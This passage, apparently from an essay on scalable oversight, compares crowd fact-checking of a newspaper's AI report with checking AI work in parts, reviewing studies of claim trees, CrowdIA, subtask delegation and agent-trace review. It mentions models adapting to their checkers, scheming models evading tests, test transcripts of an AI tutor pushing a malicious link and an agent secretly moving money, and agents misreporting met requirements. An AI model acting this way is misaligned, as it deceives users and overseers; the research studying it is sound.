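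The rule requires high confidence in each claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied it to part of an argument that a model would not make cyberattacks easier. The part had seven components, and they needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. Multiplying the probabilities as if the components were independent gave the same figure, so for a short argument the rule is hardly stricter than assuming independence. For all 300 of the newspaper's claims to be right with 95% confidence, the doubt about each would have to average one in 6,000, which no group of novices is likely to achieve. The editor would do better to find the handful of claims that "this army shelled the hospital" depends on and have the specialists check those.

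Caution reduces an overseer's confidence much more when several pieces of evidence support the same claim. If any one of ten papers would be enough to establish a conclusion, but nobody knows how their errors are related, the overseer can safely be only as confident as the strongest paper alone would justify. The other nine add nothing until somebody shows that the papers wouldn't all be wrong together.

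The rule also needs a realistic figure for the doubt about each slice, including slices on which experts disagree. Using the most pessimistic expert's figure would be safe if that expert is pessimistic enough. In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such judgements, because much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues reply that science owes much of this record to correcting its errors over time. Physicists widely believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 changed their minds. If someone wrongly declares a dangerous model safe, there may be no chance to correct the error. The objection is weaker for a newspaper report than for a safety assessment, because a newspaper can print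 a correction.

### Investigations and AI oversight compared

Open-source investigation resembles checking an AI agent's factual report more than judging whether an AI model is safe. Satellite images and flight records exist independently of the agent that cites them. But developers can't safely give an advanced model the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they must rely on indirect tests.

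Another difference is that someone who fakes a video has to find out what the checks are and work around them, whereas training can adapt a model to its checkers without anyone intending it.

| | Open-source investigations | AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Who divides the job? | An investigator who knows how such material can mislead | A person, a fixed program (as with the books) or an AI model |
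| Is there outside evidence? | Usually, such as satellite images, other footage and official records | Yes for most factual claims, but only indirect tests of whether a new model is scheming |
| Is a finding cheap to confirm? | Often, though one GroundTruth expert rejected the correct match | Yes for a wrong date or quotation, but not for the relevance of an experiment |
| Can the author adapt to the checks? | Yes, by learning what investigators look for | Yes, and automatically if developers train the model on the checkers' verdicts |

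## Judging one step without seeing the rest

A checker who reads only one passage of *Pride and Prejudice* may mistake an invitation to dance for a marriage proposal. Novices who check a newspaper's AI report claim by claim could make the same kind of error, which would count against both premise 2 (context) and premise 3 (combination). In 2020 Ought, the group behind the thought experiment about 15-minute helpers, measured how well people judge an argument when each person sees only one step.

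### Arguments about film reviews

For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought randomly picked reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An employee read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. The employee then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, in a *claim tree*, which had the claim at the top, a few subclaims supporting it, and short quotations from the review supporting each subclaim. Someone else who had read the review added quotations that counted against each step.

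Participants who hadn't read the review judged the steps separately. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it. At least four people judged each step. The researchers combined the verdicts with a *weakest-link rule*, which accepts a claim only if every step in its tree looks valid.

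The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and 2,722 judgements. The two-level trees had about four steps each. For comparison, participants judged some claims with no evidence and others with quotations directly beneath them instead of subclaims. With no evidence they guessed right on only 20 of 51 claims, so any success with the trees came from the evidence.

The table gives the best result for each version. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right.

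| What the judges saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Claim and quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Two-level tree | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

With the two-level trees, the judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. If a newspaper had its specialists check every rejected claim, they would still have to check 38 of the 49, including 14 that were true.

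Even this result overstates how well the method works, because the researchers saw the data before choosing which of the judges' estimates for a step to use and how high it had to be. The best combination used almost the lowest estimate and a threshold of 23%, so one very sceptical judge was roughly enough to reject a claim. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, precision fell to 0.60, recall to 0.25 and accuracy to 0.55, compared with an accuracy of 0.51 for rejecting every claim. Few combinations worked well, which Ought attributes to how widely judges disagreed about the same step.

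The experiment doesn't show that subclaims help either. Two-level trees did only slightly better than quotations alone, and the people who judged the top step could read up to 600 characters, compared with 400 for those who had only quotations. The employees were also told to choose claims that suited a two-level tree. Still, nine of the trees for false claims contained a step with a combined rating below 25%, while only one of the trees for true claims did. People can evidently catch some bad steps without seeing the rest, but it is unclear how often they would do so on claims that hadn't been chosen to suit a tree.

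### Two arguments that fooled the judges

Ought also examined nine false claims that passed under a more lenient setting. One was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". Both could describe teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, as other remarks in the review make clear, including one that a member of the group is a college graduate.

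Write *S* for the claim, *q* for a quotation that supports it and *t* for the full text of the review. In cases like this one, the researchers found that

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

Someone who has only the quotation should think the claim is probably true, with odds better than 3 to 2. Reading the rest of the review should lower those odds to worse than 1 to 9, a drop by a factor of more than 13. A judge who sees only the quotation and answers "probably true" is right given that evidence. Adding more such judges would only make the estimate of P(*S* | *q*) more precise, but the editor needs P(*S* | *q*, *t*).

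The person arguing against the claim could quote only 200 characters. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough to correct the impression, but in other cases the relevant remarks were scattered across a review of about 5,000 characters.

The other failure involved a film banned in China. The claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had reached the rest of the world despite the ban. Four subclaims supported it:

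- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics, but none of these quotations makes that clear. The judges overlooked the gap. The person arguing against the claim couldn't point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations and the text had no sentence they could quote to show it.

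Judges had overlooked missing evidence like this in eight of the nine cases, while ambiguous or figurative language played a part in three. Ought suggested letting people explain their objections in their own words, but had not yet tried it. A newspaper could easily do this by giving its novices a box for "what would I need to see to believe this?"

A partial view also makes people reject claims that are true. One film review described a decent woman who puts up with a racist patient, a pickup truck belching smoke and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole is positive, but no single sentence says much about the film's quality. Indirect evidence of this kind contributed to six of the 12 false alarms the researchers examined. Mistakes by the people who wrote the claims and trees contributed to eight, so better preparation would have prevented some of the false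 alarms.

### A report in which every slice passes

Suppose the newspaper's AI agent concludes that northern guns at a quarry shelled the hospital at 14:10 on Tuesday. Four novices each check one claim.

| Claim in the report | What the checker finds | What the checker doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse said the shells "came from the north" | She says so in a video clip | Earlier in the interview, she explains that she means last week's attack |
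| A satellite image from Tuesday shows northern guns at the quarry | The guns are there and the date is right | The attack came more than three hours before the satellite passed over |
| The quarry is within range of the hospital | It is 15 km away, and the guns can fire 17 km | A southern battery was also within range |
| The northern guns crossed the river at 16:00 on Tuesday | A traffic camera shows them on the bridge | They had to cross that bridge to reach the quarry |

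All four claims are true, and the novices pass each one. The conclusion is false, because the northern guns were still across the river at 14:10. No rule for combining the novices' flags can catch the error, because they raised none.

The checkers in this example lack three kinds of information. The nurse's remark has *cancelling context*, like the quotation about angry rich kids, because words outside the slice reverse its meaning. The southern battery is *missing evidence*, because the report never mentions it and so no checker's slice does either. The time of the crossing creates an *inconsistency between slices*. Together with the guns at the quarry, it refutes the report's conclusion, but the two facts are in different novices' slices.

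Such texts are not hard to produce. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) describes a set of them, made from recaps of television series and book summaries, in which the individual claims are correct but the story they tell is wrong. There is also no known way of splitting a claim that prevents this problem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, reports no criterion in the work it covers under which splitting a claim into small parts preserves its truth. According to the survey, splitting can make checking more accurate, but it also introduces noise and sometimes makes later checking harder.

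### How errors travelled in CrowdIA

In these examples, the slices are worked on in parallel. Investigators often work in a chain instead, with one person's answer becoming the next person's material. Li, Luther and North (2018) built such a chain in *CrowdIA* for workers on Mechanical Turk, each of whom saw only one slice of one step.

1. Workers rate documents for relevance, and a majority vote decides which ones to keep.
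2. Others extract the important facts from those documents, and a second group reviews the facts.
3. Others tag each fact with a possible answer, such as a suspect or a place, and with the kind of evidence it provides. The software then assembles a profile of each candidate.
4. Others compare the profiles in a knockout tournament.
5. One worker writes up the winner and another edits the text.

The software grouped documents that mentioned the same people or places, so that related material would stay together. This seems to have helped. Workers who saw an obscure document beside a clearly relevant one could recognise the connection, whereas workers in an earlier trial without such grouping could not.

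| Fictional mystery | Documents | Workers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trampled a flowerbed? | 3 | 5 | Solved |
| Who murdered Mr Boddy? | 9 | 76 | Solved |
| Where will terrorists set off a bomb? | 13 | 135 | Missed by one vote |

The bomb's target was the New York Stock Exchange. The Exchange reached the final of the tournament but lost to a carpet shop in New Jersey where the terrorists had stored the explosives. The last two workers then wrote a clear account of the carpet shop instead of the Exchange.

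Two earlier errors had different effects. Workers in the first step kept an irrelevant document, which did no lasting damage because workers in the third step found nothing in its facts to tag. Workers in the second step failed to extract the fact that one of the terrorists worked at the stock exchange, and later workers couldn't restore it because they never saw the source document. Li and colleagues believe that omissions in the second step led to the wrong answer. The early steps should keep anything doubtful, because later workers can discard what they don't need but can't tell what has been left out.

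*Dropping the Baton*, a follow-up with 325 workers, traced the errors more closely. Li and three co-authors used a longer version of the bomb mystery, with ten relevant documents and five misleading ones, and hired workers with weaker track records. They ran the chain once as before and once with the correct material supplied at the start of every step. They describe three ways errors spread.

- *Inherited errors* are gaps that pass from one step to the next. Two documents mentioned terrorists only by their aliases, so workers who saw those documents alone rated them irrelevant. Another document revealed who the aliases belonged to.
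- *Compounding errors* grow out of earlier ones. Three of the eight candidate places came from documents that should never have been kept.
- *Accidental cures* happen when later workers discard earlier mistakes without knowing that they were mistakes.

The last workers wrote an account containing all six key facts when they were given the correct material, but only one when they were given the crowd's own material. This suggests the final writers were capable enough, but most workers in the chain took whatever they received as correct, whereas experts usually go back to the originals.

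Both studies used fixed sets of fictional documents, and neither compared the chain with one person working on the whole mystery. That comparison would matter because the original CrowdIA documents were mostly single paragraphs, and one person could read them all in about ten minutes. Solving the mystery takes much longer, though, and earlier research had found it difficult even for one committed analyst.

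### Larger slices

The obvious remedy is to show each checker more context. In the geolocation pilots, workers who saw a single map square did poorly. The follow-up to CrowdIA measured the effect for documents by giving workers one at a time, three at a time or all of them at once.

| Documents per slice | Relevant documents kept in step 1 (of 10) | Facts extracted in step 2 | Relevant documents ignored in step 2 |
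|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7 | 16 | 0 |
| Three | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| All | 10 | 7 | 5 |

Workers with more documents were better at recognising which ones mattered, but worse at extracting facts from them. They also saw connections that weren't there. One worker linked a Dutch passport to a phone call from the Netherlands, although the passport was related to a different crime. Only three people rated all 15 documents together, and two of them gave careless explanations, so the bottom row is weak evidence. The chain did not end at the stock exchange at any of the three sizes.

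This suggests that how much material a novice should see depends on the question. A novice comparing rival explanations needs a lot of material at once, while one taking dates from flight records probably works best with a single record. To judge the nurse's remark, a novice needs to see more of the interview, not more of the report.

Another option is to keep the slice small and write the missing context into it. "The convoy arrived two days later" could become "The northern artillery convoy reached the quarry late on Tuesday afternoon." *Molecular Facts* (2024) sets out principles for how much context to add to a claim. It also shows how loosely defined the claims are. Different methods of splitting the same biographies produced averages of 20 to 33 facts per biography, and a sentence about an athlete's medal at a 1986 championship could count as one fact or three. Whoever rewrites the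 claim also has to know which context matters. A writer who didn't realise that the time of day was important would leave it out, and the checker would still not have it.

### Shared summaries

Checkers could instead read a summary of the whole before they judge their part. *Context Trees* (Verroios and Bernstein, 2014) tested this with a 4,193-word detective story and a 104-minute film, each cut into about 30 pieces. Workers rated how important each piece was to the plot.

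In the story, two police officers disagree about whether a man was already dead when they touched him in a burning flat. His skin felt warm to the officer who had just been handling snow and cold to the one who had been feeling her way along a hot wall. Judging a step from a partial view is hard because someone who reads only the passage about the wall has no reason to think it important.

In a context tree, workers summarise the story or film in layers, much as OpenAI's model did with books. A second set of workers then uses the summaries to rate the pieces from the top down. Verroios and Bernstein compared the ratings with those of four experienced reviewers who had read or watched the whole work. Workers with summaries did nearly as well as workers who had seen everything, and much better than workers who saw only four consecutive pieces. The top summary alone was almost as useful as the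 full procedure for the story, but not for the film, where it left out too much of the plot.

| Method | Cost for the story | Cost for the film |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker sees four pieces | $22 | $60 |
| Each worker sees everything | $40 | $80 |
| Context tree | $70 | $210 |

The tree cost about three times as much as the isolated slices because workers go through all the pieces once on the way up and again on the way down, and write and read summaries in between. It also cost far more than having four people watch the entire film, so summaries are worth paying for only when the material is too long for one person.

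An AI report may be short enough for every novice to read in full, even if checking its 300 claims takes weeks. A novice can read 10,000 words in a little over half an hour. That adds about 6% to the work of someone who then spends ten hours checking 20 claims, but it is far too long for a crowd worker who does one five-minute task. This is a good reason to prefer a few dozen committed novices to thousands of casual ones.

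However, reading the report or a summary of it may bias novices toward its claims. A novice who has just read that northern guns shelled the hospital may too readily accept a blurry image as showing northern guns. If every novice reads the same summary, they could all miss the same error. The context-tree experiment did not test this risk, because its workers were rating importance, not looking for errors, and nobody had given them a false summary.

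### A checker for the whole

Somebody could also check all the slices together. In *CrowdTrace*, Li, Belghith and colleagues gave this job to 19 people with no experience of crowdsourcing. Each had an hour to audit the crowd's work on the 15-document bomb mystery. The software showed the original documents and the results of all five steps in columns. Auditors could trace any fact back to its source or forward to the conclusion, and search for a name everywhere at once.

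Two of the researchers, who knew the solution, had listed 26 important problems in the crowd's work. Between them, the auditors found all 26, and 15 of the problems were each found by six or more auditors. All 19 auditors noticed that the crowd had missed a terrorist's alias. They searched for his name and found it in two documents that had gone to different workers. This is encouraging for catching inconsistencies between slices, which may be nearly invisible to the separate checkers but obvious to someone who compares the slices. At the newspaper, one person with a timeline of every dated claim in the report would soon see that the guns crossed the river after the attack.

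Individual auditors were much less reliable than the group. Three irrelevant documents had wrongly passed the same step and seemed about equally hard to spot, yet 13 auditors noticed one of them, 12 noticed another and only five noticed the third. Three auditors chosen at random from the 19 would all have missed that third document 38% of the time. Only one auditor noticed that a fact about one of the terrorists had dropped out of the final account, and a random group of three would have missed that 84% of the time. One auditor spent most of the hour looking for a connection between an irrelevant person and the attack.

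The auditors also wrote new tasks for crowd workers to repair the problems. Other workers rated about three-quarters of the instructions clear, but Li and colleagues did not test whether the repairs led to the right answer. The 15 short documents are also far fewer than the sources behind 300 claims, so a newspaper would probably need several people to look across all the material, each concentrating on something different, such as times, places or the few claims that the conclusion depends on. Their hours would add to those of the novices who check the slices, and if the specialists do this work themselves, the crowd saves them less time.

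An auditor who reads only the report still won't find the southern battery. The CrowdTrace auditors could recover facts the crowd had overlooked because they had the original documents on screen. The newspaper's agent chose its own sources, and whatever it left out could be in any other source. Somebody has to search beyond the report for who else had guns within range of the hospital.

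## Experiments with raters who check AI answers in parts

Ought's judges and the CrowdIA workers checked arguments written by people or puzzles with a fixed set of documents. Two experiments from 2026 are closer to the newspaper's plan. In both, an AI model split questions into parts, paid raters handled some of the parts, and the researchers compared the results with those of raters and models working alone. They are therefore the most direct evidence on premise 1 (slices that novices can judge) and premise 6 (people add correct verdicts to those of AI checkers).

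### Splitting the questions a model was unsure of

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* draws 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some required searching the web or reading a long text, others required postgraduate science, and some asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the main test questions correctly, while the majority answer of unaided raters was correct on 49.9%.

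The researchers then tried *subtask delegation* on 191 questions about which the model was least confident.

1. The model split each question into parts, almost nine on average, and answered each part with a confidence score.
2. Raters had to answer the parts on which the model's confidence was below 0.8. They could also correct the others.
3. The model combined all the answers into a final one.

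They set aside 69 of these questions for tuning and scored the other 122. The table shows how many each method got right.

| Type of question | Number | Raters alone | Model alone | Delegation | Parts sent to raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts found by web search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 48.6% |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Very hard exam questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 32.6% |
| Logic and language puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 23.0% |
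| Postgraduate science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 21.2% |
| Possible deception by an AI | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 | 5.4% |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 | 20.0% |

Delegation beat raters alone by 10 percentage points on web searches, 25 on long stories and 18 on hard exam questions. Those gains amount to two, four and two questions, so chance could account for much of them. People also contributed almost nothing to the gain on long stories, because the model answered nearly all the parts itself and delegation did exactly as well as the model alone.

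Web search is the most encouraging case for premise 1, since delegation beat both the raters and the model. A typical question was which politician took up a post in the same year as two other events. A novice can search for each event separately and easily combine the answers. Many claims in the newspaper's report, such as which aircraft left which airport on a certain date, have the same structure.

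The science questions often required several pieces of expert knowledge at once, and the model was sometimes confident about intermediate steps that were wrong, so no rater had to work on those steps. For some logic puzzles, the model translated each person's statement into formal logic but never made solving the puzzle one of the parts, so raters couldn't supply the difficult step.

### How the question about deception disappeared

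Delegation produced no correct answers to the 17 deception questions, although the raters had answered nine correctly without it. The researchers attribute this to how the model divided the transcripts. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model produced ten parts about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model wrote 14 parts about topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered all of them itself.

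This explains why the raters couldn't help, but it probably doesn't fully explain the zero score. The questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would have got about half of them right. Even answering "not suspicious" every time would have been correct for the harmless transcripts, about a third of the original sets. The combined answers may therefore often not have addressed the question at all.

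A newspaper could make the same mistake if it asked a model to divide an official's statement into facts to check. Novices might confirm the date, the place and the number of casualties without anyone asking whether the official was misleading reporters. The fact-checker who divided up the Fauci clip avoided this mistake by asking what Fauci was talking about when he made the remark.

### Pre-filled answers

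Shi and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, tested a revised method on a much larger scale in the summer of 2026. They used 3,957 items from eight datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a household robot should refuse an instruction and whether a trading agent's report to its manager was deceptive. The 416 raters made 35,613 judgements, three per item in each of three conditions. Some raters had no help, others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasons, and the rest used subtask delegation with Gemini 3 Flash.

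The model now had to state the overall purpose of the task and explain how each part was relevant to it. With this change, delegation no longer sharply reduced accuracy on deception. Raters who used delegation scored 48.0% on one deception dataset, compared with 46.9% alone, and 71.7% on the other, compared with about 61% alone. Gemini alone also scored 71.7% on the second dataset, so the raters may have added little there.

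Gemini answered each part several times. If its answers mostly agreed, the rater saw an answer already filled in and could edit it. Otherwise the rater saw an empty box. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, the model filled in 96% of the boxes, and 86.5% of sessions had no empty boxes. The raters were supposed to supply knowledge the model lacked, but they mostly reviewed its answers.

| Items | Raters alone | Raters with delegation |
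|---|---|---|
| All 3,957 | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Those Gemini got right | about 78% | about 89% |
| Those Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy rose only because Gemini was right more often than it was wrong. Gemini got about 1,450 items wrong, and the raters' most common answer was right on roughly 525 of those without help and about 315 with delegation. An editor who looked only at overall accuracy would think the method worked and would not see that the raters missed about 210 more of Gemini's errors with delegation.

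Some individual items show how this could happen. One asked which of two AI replies a user had preferred. Three raters without help all chose the right one. Three others received sub-questions that Gemini had already answered, and all chose the wrong one. One sub-question was "Which option is better overall?", so Gemini's answer gave the raters the conclusion they were supposed to reach themselves.

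Pre-filled answers can also mislead raters when the model's final answer is correct. The answer to one question was a Danish film director whose birth year was a certain number of years after those of two other people. Gemini answered correctly, but the raters never saw its final answer. They saw only parts of the reasoning, each with a different person filled in as the starting point, and arrived at three different wrong directors.

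### Why the comparison is not a causal estimate

We can't conclude that delegation itself caused the whole fall from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or care. For the household robot tasks, only 11 people made all the unaided judgements, compared with 43 for delegation, so a few unusually good raters could have made the unaided group look better.

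Shi and colleagues counted Gemini as wrong on an item if it answered incorrectly when working alone. For two of the datasets, Gemini could search the web when working alone but not when helping raters, so the suggestions raters saw may have differed from its original answers. Each form of help also used only one model, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

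Even the software that reads the answers can create a false effect. On the cultural questions, an early version discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of their format, but only 0.08% of those from delegation. This difference produced most of delegation's apparent advantage on that dataset until the researchers corrected the software.

Still, deference probably explains much of the pattern. When raters saw candidate answers from Sonnet, their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong also fell, from 36.7% to 20.6%. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, raters who saw the model's two most likely answers did 17.4 points better when the model was right and 5.3 points better when it was wrong, but the second gain was not significant. A newspaper should probably leave the boxes empty or have its novices record a verdict before they see the model's. Shi and colleagues also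 cite earlier work in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its conclusion.

### What people can add to a second model

The results for unaided raters are the best evidence for premise 6. On 12.7% of all items, their most common answer was right and Sonnet's was wrong. The raters hadn't seen Sonnet's answers, so these are errors they could have corrected, not ones they did. On another 15.5% of items, Sonnet was right and the raters were wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

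A second AI model would be a cheaper source of other opinions than people, but it would share more of Sonnet's errors. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini in which items they got right, compared with 0.41 between people and the models. The table compares the two possible partners using the study's results for the 3,163 test items.

| Partner for Sonnet | Only the partner right | Only Sonnet right | At least one right |
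|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 7.9% | 10.0% | 74.9% |
| Three unaided raters | 12.1% | 14.5% | 79.1% |

When Sonnet made an error, people gave the correct answer about 1.5 times as often as Gemini did, even though Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. People were particularly good at recognising dangerous instructions. On one group of household robot tasks, they correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted.

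Some of the raters' apparent corrections must have been luck. About half of the items had only two possible answers, and on those, someone flipping a coin would be right on half of Sonnet's errors. But luck can't explain why the raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 10% of the questions that required a web search and a written answer. Raters who were only guessing also wouldn't have come so close to the models' overall accuracy.

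The 12.7% does not estimate how many errors people would catch in ordinary AI work, because Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. They did this because people can't add much if a model is nearly always right. Stronger models than these two are now available and may leave fewer errors that an untrained rater can correct.

A fair test of premise 6 would compare AI checkers with and without people at equal cost, and this experiment doesn't do that either. The raters received $15 for a session of about an hour. The same money could buy many answers from several different models, and a mixed group of models might share fewer errors than Sonnet and Gemini do. So the experiment supports the claim that people have something to add, but not that they are the best use of a newspaper's budget.

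### Why routing failed to use the difference

A system that has one answer from a person and another from a model needs a way to choose between them. Researchers call this *routing*. If the model's answer is the default, then

accuracy after routing = model's accuracy + errors corrected − right answers replaced with wrong ones.

Sending every item to the raters would lower Sonnet's accuracy from 65.3% to 62.5%, because they would correct its errors on 12.7% of items but get wrong another 15.5% that it had right. Routing helps only if it sends the raters mainly items that they get right and the model gets wrong. Shi and colleagues tried various routing rules in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the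 model alone, whichever was more accurate.

The main difficulty is that confidence is a poor guide to who is right. When one answer was correct and the other incorrect, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the correct one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement among the raters was a worse guide, at 64%. On the deception questions in the earlier study, the model's confidence was no better than guessing.

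Another measure of confidence was how often a model gave the same answer when asked five times. This measure fails if the model makes the same mistake every time. On the unsafe household tasks, one rule kept Sonnet's answer on 39 items where Sonnet was wrong all five times and the raters were right. A rule that used people's answers only when Gemini's confidence was low did so for 54 of the 3,163 test items and made 15 of the 418 possible corrections. Another rule always used Gemini's answer and so made none. Rules that used people's answers more often corrected more errors but also replaced more correct answers.

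A newspaper's novices should therefore also check some claims that the AI agent considers certain, especially those on which the conclusion depends.

The newspaper could also send disagreements to a specialist, which these experiments didn't test. Suppose the specialist reviewed the items in the table above on which only one partner was right, and always chose correctly. About 45% of the disagreements between Sonnet and the raters would be Sonnet's errors, almost the same share as for the disagreements between Sonnet and Gemini. Each review would therefore be about equally likely to expose an error by Sonnet, but using raters instead of Gemini would expose half again as many errors and require half again as many reviews. Sonnet and the raters were both wrong on about a fifth of the items. The specialist would still miss most of these shared errors, because when a question has only two possible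 answers, two wrong answers agree and the item isn't sent for review.

### Research after seeing the answer

Checkers might defer less if they had more time and could look things up. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The two-choice questions covered surgery, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online without using AI. They knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was correct 75% of the time.

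Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. This simple form of division did not help. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it, and the difference was not significant. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 75% without catching any errors, so overall accuracy may not show whether someone checked the answers. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. The researchers offered later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this did not prevent the increase in confidence.

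Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have become more confident in a conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. This *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is a particular danger when people check an answer in parts. A novice who checks a mistaken explanation and confirms four true statements that were never in doubt may feel surer of its conclusion.

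Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers and were right 73% of the time. Two scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two did worse than almost everyone. Ten people are too few to show whether independent research is better, but the result suggests that the AI's answer added little accuracy beyond what 20 minutes of searching would have provided. People who haven't seen the AI's answer also can't defer to it.

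In an earlier experiment, 192 people questioned a chat model about four similar problems. Their accuracy was 71%, below the model's own 75%. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. That half was more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. The researchers hadn't planned to compare the cases where the model was wrong, so this result needs repeating. If it holds, a newspaper could give novices the strongest case against a claim as well as the evidence for it.

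The researchers also reanalysed the 2022 trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with a chat assistant did better than both the assistant alone and unaided people. They suspect that some participants answered questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. This works while people know things that the model doesn't, but it can't catch the model's errors on questions whose answers they don't know. In the published 2026 version, Recchia and colleagues caution that their failure to find an overall benefit applies only to the simple methods they tested and is only weak evidence about scalable oversight in general.

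### Missed errors in an agent's work

The newspaper's novices would have to judge what an agent did as well as its final answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people check an agent's *trace*, its record of actions, reasons and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants from a large technology company who were familiar with AI agents.

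In the first study, participants supervised Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and lets people step in while it works. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the correct answer.

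The second study tested different summaries of an agent's finished work. Participants caught 39% of the wrong outputs with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited explanation and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type of summary came with different tasks, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. That doesn't make the answer right, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong price.

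In the third study, the researchers combined the full trace with the list of requirements, linked each requirement to its evidence, and compared the result with the ordinary trace.

| | Ordinary trace | Trace with requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

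The new display made checking faster and eliminated two false alarms, but participants accepted as many wrong outputs as before and felt more certain about them. The counts of accepted outputs are derived from the reported averages. With only 12 participants, the study is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Still, its results give a newspaper reason not to treat its checkers' confidence as evidence that a report is sound.

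The list divided the agent's work into short questions, much as a supervising expert might, but it was based on the agent's account of that work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the list showed a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence. Participants often checked the parts that were easy to settle, such as arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. One said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." The participant could not tell whether the agent's search was complete.

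### The arrangement these experiments did not test

In both delegation experiments, a model divided the task and answered the parts for which its confidence was high enough. In the first, it also combined the results, and in the second, it could draft a final answer for the rater to review. The raters had no supervising expert who could add a missing question, correct their approach partway through or make the final decision. They had experience with AI-related tasks, but no training comparable to the half semester that students in OSINT Research Studios received.

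The experiments are therefore much better evidence about model-led division than about the investigators' arrangement. A human expert might well have asked whether the gardening tutor was behaving suspiciously, and GroundTruth's experts had to turn a photograph into a form novices could use before the crowd could help. But an expert who has read the AI's report may also accept that the questions it covers are the ones that matter. Expert supervision alone also wouldn't stop novices from deferring to answers a model had already filled in.

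A direct test would take AI reports with known errors and randomly assign novices to slices written by an expert or by a model. In each group, some novices would see the model's answers already filled in, and the rest would see empty boxes. The researchers would then count how many of the AI's errors each group caught, how many sound claims it flagged and how many hours the expert spent. They could tell whether the novices were worth their cost by comparing them with a group of AI checkers given the same budget.

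## Deceptive material and hostile checkers

Most of the faults in the experiments so far were accidental. Someone who wanted the newspaper to blame the wrong army for shelling the hospital would choose the faults carefully. A divided check is vulnerable to three kinds of attack.

- *Sabotage.* A checker deliberately passes false claims or flags true ones.
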